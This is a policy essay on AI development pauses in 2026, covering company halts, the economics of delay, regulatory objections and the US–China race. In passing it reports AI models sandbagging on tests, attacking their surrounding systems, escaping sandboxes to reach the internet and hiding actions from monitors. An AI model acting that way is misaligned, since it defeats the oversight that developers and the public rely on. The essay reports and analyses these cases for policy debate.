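The self-improvement threshold could trigger too late. A model reaches Critical if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If that speed lasted three months, OpenAI would make fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the second condition was met. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is well short of the fivefold speedup required. A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI would respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes this or by assuming the highest plausible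 score.

The framework got its most serious trial in August 2026. Late on 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra except work that met new security controls, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration about the delay.

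OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion, since waiting for proof would have left the model in a less secure environment for weeks. The proof came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, declared the safeguards good enough for release.

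Some development of Astra continued throughout the 25 days between the suspicion and the all-clear. A defender of the framework could say that it worked, because the point of threatening to stop is to get the safeguards built. OpenAI's tests do show improvement. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI baited the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what score was good enough.

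A bigger weakness is that the Hugging Face breach happened below the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. The framework is meant to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the breach did far less harm than that. Still, OpenAI lost track of what its agents were doing before its models reached the level at which it had promised to halt. The thresholds are based on models' capabilities, but the trouble in July came mainly from the models' behavior and OpenAI's poor monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company needs to go beyond its current framework.

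### What companies stopped in 2026

Companies stopped a good deal of work in 2026, but rarely because a model had crossed a capability threshold. The table lists the main pauses and delays that Anthropic and OpenAI chose themselves, excluding releases that the US government blocked.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
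| February | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Testing, including by METR | Company's judgement | About four months | Anyone, since the product was missing |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Work on its safeguards | Unwanted behaviour | Not given | No outsider named |
| From 23 July | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments | Other training | Incidents during tests | Several weeks for the environments | No outsider named |
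| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research under new controls | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | No outsider named |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | The breach and Astra's abilities | Several weeks | No outsider named |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met it | Possible Critical cyber ability | Until each piece of work complied | No outsider named |
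| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and most internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its defences | A model reached the internet | 11 days | No outsider named |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | Anyone, since the product was missing |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Existing models and smaller research | None, by its account | At least six weeks | Embedded evaluators, if given access |

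Five of the nine pauses came after something had already gone wrong. One of these was OpenAI's first, which *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes to behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Only the pause on 7 August resulted from a capability threshold alone, though Astra's abilities also helped delay the largest training run.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came close to what a conditional pause is meant to do, because the company held the model back before its customers had it. Its own researchers raised concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved, which suggests that companies should set thresholds for behaviour as well as for capability.

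The September pause was the broadest. OpenAI began it after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and at first gave no end date. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

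During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, and used them to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems before resuming and found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The results are reassuring about October. But OpenAI had also restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after introducing what it described as stronger security requirements, and 23 days later a model reached the internet again. Evidently, either the August halts were too short to fix everything that mattered, or the new requirements didn't yet cover enough of OpenAI's research.

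It is hard for outsiders to tell whether October's fixes are better. On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

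Anthropic's delay is even harder to check, because the start date of a training run is private, while anyone can see that a promised product hasn't appeared. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing on 26 October about a delay of more than a month, so the decision was at least a month old when Amodei presented it to the public. The filing also makes the delay more believable, because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates, but METR's stay at Anthropic ended on 29 October.

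These cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. OpenAI halted its most valuable research for 11 days, though no law required it to. Fortune (2026) reports that it also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. The cases are much weaker evidence that companies would stop for as long as the danger required. Nearly all the halts left other frontier work running, the known training halts lasted days or weeks, and the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe.

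A supporter of conditional pauses can conclude from this that the promise would be stronger if an outside body set the threshold, ran the test and had to approve the restart. That would also address Anthropic's worry about competitors, provided the rule bound them too. It still wouldn't help with dangers that nobody can yet test for.

### What stopping cost the companies

Both companies say these halts were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring systems are a continuing expense, since they use about 20% as much computing power as whatever they monitor. OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. It hasn't said how much either pause cost.

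Anthropic describes the drawback of pausing mainly as lost time. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June (quoted in Tech Trenches). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, for the pretraining delay, the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

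Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. Investors could already have read about the delay in the October filing. Anthropic had also released new versions of its main products three weeks earlier, so the delay didn't affect what it was selling that quarter.

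Any loss would come later. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because Anthropic's American rivals are so close and Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. If a six-week delay in pretraining delays release by the same amount, and nobody else slows down, Anthropic would lose 23% of a six-month lead, 12% of a twelve-month lead, or nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

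## The case against pausing or slowing

Opponents of a pause worry more about its effects on the public than about a company losing its lead. Four of their objections would apply even if one country did all the world's AI development. They say that delay leads to avoidable deaths and lost income, that AI spreads too slowly to need drastic limits, that rules protect the biggest companies from competition, and that the power to stop AI is dangerous in itself.

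### What delay costs in lives and growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones builds a simple model of the choice. He assumes that advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. In the model, society can stop at any point and keep its gains.

Society should continue with AI as long as another year's growth outweighs another year's risk. To compare them, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so the gain exceeds the loss. But as people get richer, they have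 more to lose, and extra money does less for them. Once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, the gain and the loss are equal and society should stop.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

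| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 2, the average American in the model already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any amount of money could bring, so there is little reason to gamble for more. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop at once in all three cases, because the expected loss is 12% and the gain is still 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

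The economic case against delay depends mostly on medical advances, because longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk much more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, society faces that risk only once, when it adopts AI. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% in return for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%.

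The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, takes the medical argument further. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, though. If better medicine added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

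Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In most versions of his model, the best delay is no more than a few years, and longer waits make sense mainly when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. So he would often move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument against pausing early, but it is close to the case for a conditional pause.

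Bostrom's model also overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a one-year delay must lower it to about 18% to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but only to about 19.4% at the actual rate. Even the second figure assumes that delaying AI by a year delays cures by a year. If AI-designed drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, a short delay to the next model may reduce the backlog without delaying cures.

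A bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, and his earlier work showed that someone who counts those generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the argument more sharply, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he evidently doesn't expect faster AI development to save his life.

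Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that waiting tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if AI accounts for a large part of that risk, and to increase it otherwise.

Jones leaves out the main reason for pausing, that waiting might make AI safer, though he acknowledges that this could justify a delay. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds this possibility to the model, and in corrected code from August 2025, some pause is best under certain assumptions. A slowdown might even bring the benefits sooner, a hope that Rao (2026) sums up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could happen if the slowdown prevented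 a disaster that would otherwise lead governments to shut the industry down for years.

### AI as a normal technology

Other critics think AI will change the world too gradually to justify limits on training it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

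A new model can appear suddenly, but companies need time to build products with it and people need time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't risk crashes to train them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

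Narayanan and Kapoor believe that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so the speed of research has little effect on either. An opponent of pausing can't fully rely on both this argument and the first objection, because if companies and hospitals will take decades to absorb today's models, delaying the next one by a year does them little harm.

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a new management structure to use a model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026. They propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks from any source. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find security flaws, pay people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic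 DNA. Restricting AI relies on a single barrier, and they think it gains a few months at most before freely available models catch up. One discovery that made training much cheaper could then break that barrier, and a country that had neglected its defences would suffer more.

Some opponents of a pause point out that automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them well because they had better access to their own systems. These opponents also admit that defence takes time to catch up. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

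They call a government measure "extraordinary" if it takes effect before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, Amodei's proposed law is less extraordinary than the orders that blocked new models earlier in 2026, because Congress would have to pass it.

The events of 2026 especially challenge the original essay's view of research speed, which matters more than the essay allowed if AI can cause harm while a company is still developing it. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and the research model behind most of it was never meant for deployment. According to Freedom Bunker, a right-leaning site, Britain's AI Security Institute also logged 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're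 Lucky* lists two more incidents that came to light later, a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their account of jobs and growth but thought the dangers in cybersecurity and biology were abnormal. Their reply is mainly about people misusing AI, though, and it came out two months before the breach, in which nobody had told the agents to attack. Better defences at Hugging Face would still have helped, which supports the case for resilience, but they would not have helped OpenAI notice what its agents were doing.

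The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a different criticism, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and then quickly overcome the obstacles that slow it today. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed automated research in an August 2026 essay on two case studies, listed in *At a glance* as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". That claim is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, because AI can speed up well-specified work without being able to choose a good research question. But the claim is about what agents can't do "yet", so a policy that depends on it needs checking every few months.

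Resilience and a slowdown are also compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that good pre-release testing of models could give defenders time to prepare. They concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, and that the US government is bad at this. A supporter of pacing could reasonably answer that hospitals are slow to improve their defences, so they need threats to develop more slowly.

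### Rules that protect the largest companies

Large companies can pay lawyers and auditors and wait for months, but small ones often can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he described its lobbying as a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he called federal testing of models a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for long queues.

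A queue for testing is a realistic worry. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks from mid-October, and METR usually needs a week or two to measure one model's time horizon, so a single tester would fall behind even one company. Testing only the models that advance the frontier would shorten the queue. A legal deadline for the tester would limit the wait, but it would be useful only if models didn't pass automatically when the tester was late.

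Start-up founders and supporters of open models make similar complaints. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep competitors out. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has released many models with public weights, said AI companies should police themselves without forming a cartel. The financial commentator Ed Dowd objected that open-source rivals would have to meet standards designed by the leading companies.

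Hot Air, a conservative site, published a complaint that draft legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and according to the complaint, today's leading models use around 10²⁷, a hundred times Anthropic's figure. Amodei says the regulation his company supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". That is hard to reconcile with a threshold that dozens of models had passed by mid-2025.

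The threshold of 10²⁵ operations would still exempt most start-ups. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 7 million hours to reach it, which would cost around $14 million at $2 an hour. A small company that builds products on someone else's model would use far less computation, but a well-funded company training its own model might reach the threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, so a threshold set there would apply to far fewer newcomers.

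A compute threshold meant to spare small developers would eventually cover them, because officials would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved. Amodei's capability thresholds wouldn't need lowering for that reason, but a start-up that made a very capable model cheaply would face the same tests as Google.

For models above its threshold, Amodei's June framework would require companies to protect the weights from theft. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, and can't recall them if a regulator later orders it to withdraw the model. For the most powerful models, this requirement amounts to a ban on open release, and exempting small companies would not solve the problem. People who fear that anyone could use those models to make a weapon may welcome a ban, but it would leave the strongest AI in the hands of a few companies.

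Hot Air also makes the broader allegation that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Some ties are likely because AI safety is a small field, and a licensing law should require evaluators to disclose their ties and should bar those with a financial stake. But METR published a higher estimate of Anthropic's acceleration than the company's own and complained about what Anthropic had removed from its report, which a captive auditor usually wouldn't do.

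Accusations about motive can't show whether a rule is good. The analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere but says a slowdown would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, notes that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Both can be right, and a slowdown could still reduce risk. It is more useful for legislators to ask whether a rule would burden the largest companies more than their challengers. A waiting period for frontier models probably would, while a licence that every developer needs probably wouldn't.

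### The power to stop AI

Le Pogam objected mainly to the regulator. He said Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control its kill switch. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", referring to the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

A government with the power to stop training runs could threaten to use it to make a company drop a critic as a customer, favour the president's allies or change what its model tells voters. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, raises the worry that enforcing a halt would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and that the best-connected companies would benefit. A body with authority over every country would be worse in one way, because a developer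 it treated unfairly could not escape by moving abroad.

Bostrom describes several ways a pause could backfire. Enforcing it might require a system of control strong enough to push society towards totalitarianism. Governments would be tempted to demand an exemption for national security, and that exemption could move AI development into the military, where the public sees less of it and a leader planning a coup could use it.

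Governments have overreached in restricting technology before. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s American officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving the government a way to read every private message, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on AI would be harder to roll back, since each new technology with dangerous uses would give governments a reason to seek the same powers again. They also ask supporters of strong measures where they would stop, and whether they would restrict publicly available models or the movement of researchers between countries.

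One way to reduce the danger is to split up the power. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal government relations, says that under the company's draft bill the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. No single official could stop a developer. But courts are slow, and a model that might escape or help build a weapon could do harm before the court ruled. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considers the bill far too weak. Congress could let the department order a short emergency halt that would lapse unless a judge extended it, roughly as American courts handle other urgent restraining orders.

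A regulator with the discretion to judge each model case by case has many chances to play favourites. A flat ban on training runs above a published size would be harder to abuse in this way because it leaves much less to officials' judgment, although it stops more development. So people who fear a politicised regulator might prefer a blunt pause to Amodei's more flexible thresholds. They would still have to accept the inspections needed to enforce the pause.

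Leaving AI unregulated wouldn't prevent a concentration of power either. A few executives already decide which models to train and what safeguards are good enough, and voters can't remove them. If superintelligence is possible, the company that controls it could become more powerful than any regulator. The objection is a good reason to want courts, time limits and published reasons in any law that lets officials stop AI, but not a reason to let only the companies stop it.

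### Investors, customers, patients and poorer countries

Investors have mostly stayed calm. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, published after Amodei's September essay, the asset manager Invesco said that demand for computing power comes mainly from training better models and from growing use. A real slowdown would threaten the first, but Invesco expected use to keep growing as existing abilities became cheaper. It doubted that the companies were serious about slowing down and thought the episode would be short-lived. Chip makers and data centre owners would have more to lose if Invesco turned out to be wrong.

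Business customers might gain from a slowdown. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that most companies are far from making full use of the AI abilities they already have. It cites surveys in which 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but fewer than 10% used agents in almost any given business function. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of American working hours by August 2025. That is low, but well above the range Narayanan and Kapoor reported for a year earlier, if the two estimates are comparable. A company whose product depends on the next model's abilities would presumably be less willing to wait.

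Patients have the most obvious reason to object. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a conservative commentary on the employees' July petition, asks whether someone should tell a man with advanced cancer that an international committee's chosen pace has banned his treatment. None of the main proposals would ban a treatment, but a slower pace could delay one that nobody has invented yet. The commentator is speaking for the patient, but Bostrom cites a study from the 1990s that asked patients directly. More than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Because they valued their time so highly, they have a reason to want cures soon and also a reason not to risk the time they have.

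Poorer countries have more to gain from fast growth and less to lose. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also means ensuring access for everyone, especially in the global South. In Jones's model, when γ is 2 and the yearly extinction risk is 2%, the average American should want AI to stop at once, but someone who consumes half as much should want it to continue for more than five years, accepting a total extinction risk of about 10%. This assumes that the growth reaches poorer people as quickly as everyone else, which often didn't happen with earlier technologies. They would face the extinction risk whether or not the growth reached them, and the bills now before Congress would leave the choice to American officials.

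## Would rivals overtake whoever slows down?

A company can slow only itself, and the US government can slow only the companies it has power over. Opponents of a slowdown therefore ask what other companies and other countries would do in the meantime, and an answer that works for companies can fail for countries.

A company that slows down alone loses customers, and with them some of the revenue that pays for its chips. It may also lose researchers who want to work on the best models. If a less careful rival takes its place, the world gets the dangerous model anyway. Amodei also thinks a careful company has less influence when it falls behind. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He believes this works best for the leading company, though he admits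 that a leader also speeds up the whole field.

If Congress slowed every American company equally, none of them would lose ground to another, but Chinese developers could catch up. The United States could then lose military power as well as sales. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Nobody can legislate for both countries the way Congress can for American companies. Chinese officials could also object to both countries slowing equally, because China would stay behind.

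### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The objection's strength depends on what each side wants most. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The tables rank the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's ranking first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does. If B slows, A would rather win alone (4) than slow down together (3). If B races, A would rather race too (2) than fall behind (1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

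| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, A wants to slow if B slows and race if B races, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the rankings are treated as payoff amounts, A should slow whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to slow.

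The tables differ only in whether a developer would rather win alone or have everyone slow down, which depends on how dangerous its own racing is. Suppose racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would also hit the winner. Slowing together is then better only if the disaster is more than 20 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that a superhuman system would kill everyone has no reason to race, but someone who thinks AI is mostly safe and that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest faces a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides may also disagree about which game they are playing, in which case the more worried side can't count on the other to slow down.

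The size of the lead also matters, because it determines how much a leader loses by slowing alone. If slowing alone is worth 1.5 to A in the stag hunt instead of 1, the chance that B will also slow has to be only one in three, rather than one in two, for slowing to be A's better choice. A leader far enough ahead to keep its lead after slowing could slow without waiting for anyone else.

Company heads often talk as if they were in a stag hunt, as Hassabis did when he made his support for a pause conditional on others pausing. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing, since saying it would do them no harm and might persuade a rival to slow down.

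### How far ahead the leaders are

Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart and usually lead Chinese companies by no more than six to twelve months. He has a reason to understate these leads, because a shorter lead makes Anthropic's six-week delay look like a bigger sacrifice, but independent estimates of the lead over Chinese companies are similar.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore adds two months to the American lead.

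In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind closed models on average. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. Such a short gap limits what a pause could do even if every leading company obeyed it. If developers of open models carried on for a year, anyone could probably download a model as capable as the ones the companies had stopped at, and no company could switch it off.

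A lead of a few months represents more progress when AI is improving faster. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

### Does slowing the leader slow the follower?

Suppose a leader is six months ahead and pauses for a month and a half. A follower that continues at full speed cuts the lead to 4.5 months. If half the follower's progress depends on copying the leader, and the pause leaves it nothing new to copy, it gains only 0.75 months.

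| Follower's speed during the pause | Lead after six weeks | Length of pause that uses up the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 4.9 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 5.25 months | 12 months |

Under all of these assumptions, a country with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a six-week pause, but it would lose that lead if it alone halted training indefinitely.

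ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones, and compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, which is called distillation. They can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue for slowing American companies without waiting for China, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and weights to steal.

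The best estimate of how much distillation narrows the American lead comes from IFP, an American think tank, as described by ChinaTalk. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that lead, leaving 6.5 months. That is close to the gap Epoch AI observes, which gives the estimate some support, though IFP had little evidence for the distillation figure.

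That estimate concerns the size of the gap, so it doesn't mean that copying accounts for half of China's speed. A follower can move exactly as fast as the leader while copying keeps the gap small. A developer six months behind can also still learn from everything the leader has published in those six months, so a six-week pause might not slow it until much later. For a short pause, 4.5 months is therefore probably closer to the truth than 5.25. Copying becomes more important in a slowdown that lasts a year or more.

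IFP's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much limits on computing power would shrink the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. If a law halved the computing power that American companies could use to develop models, their natural lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still let rivals close half of that gap, the observed lead would fall from 6.5 months to a little under 5. ChinaTalk likewise argues, in general terms, that companies could give up a lot of their computing power and lose less ground than people expect.

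Stricter limits would set companies back much further. The AI Futures Project's quota would let a company use no more than 5% of its computing power for undisclosed work. A company that now uses half its computing power for development would face a tenfold cut, equivalent to a setback of almost 11 months on the same scale. The quota's 25% share for published safety research would make up for some of that, but Chinese developers could also read the results.

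Holding back finished models wouldn't slow development, and it would affect rivals differently than a slowdown would. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. The American lead would look smaller to the public, but the real lead would stay about the same or even grow.

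Chinese developers are often good at doing more with less computation, and this is the usual reply to IFP's estimate. ChinaTalk doubts that it makes up for their shortage of chips, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also reach American companies.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and flagging suspicious requests has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. If these defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, and American companies could slow down for longer without being overtaken. But an American slowdown would hold back Chinese developers less if they no longer copied American models. Someone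 arguing for a slowdown therefore can't count in full both the longer lead and Chinese developers' reliance on copying.

The defences are weakest for coding. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still see the files the model edits and the commands it runs. A Chinese developer can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running tests. The Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on this kind of coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. In September, Anthropic described a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research and for breaking into computers.

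ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. The arithmetic supports this for the moderate measures ChinaTalk considers. It is much less reassuring for a company that slows alone, because its American rivals are only a few months behind and have the chips to train strong models without copying anyone.

### What rivals did while Anthropic and OpenAI paused

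Google kept releasing models in the autumn. Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four Gemini 4 models, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". On 29 November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit such self-improvement.

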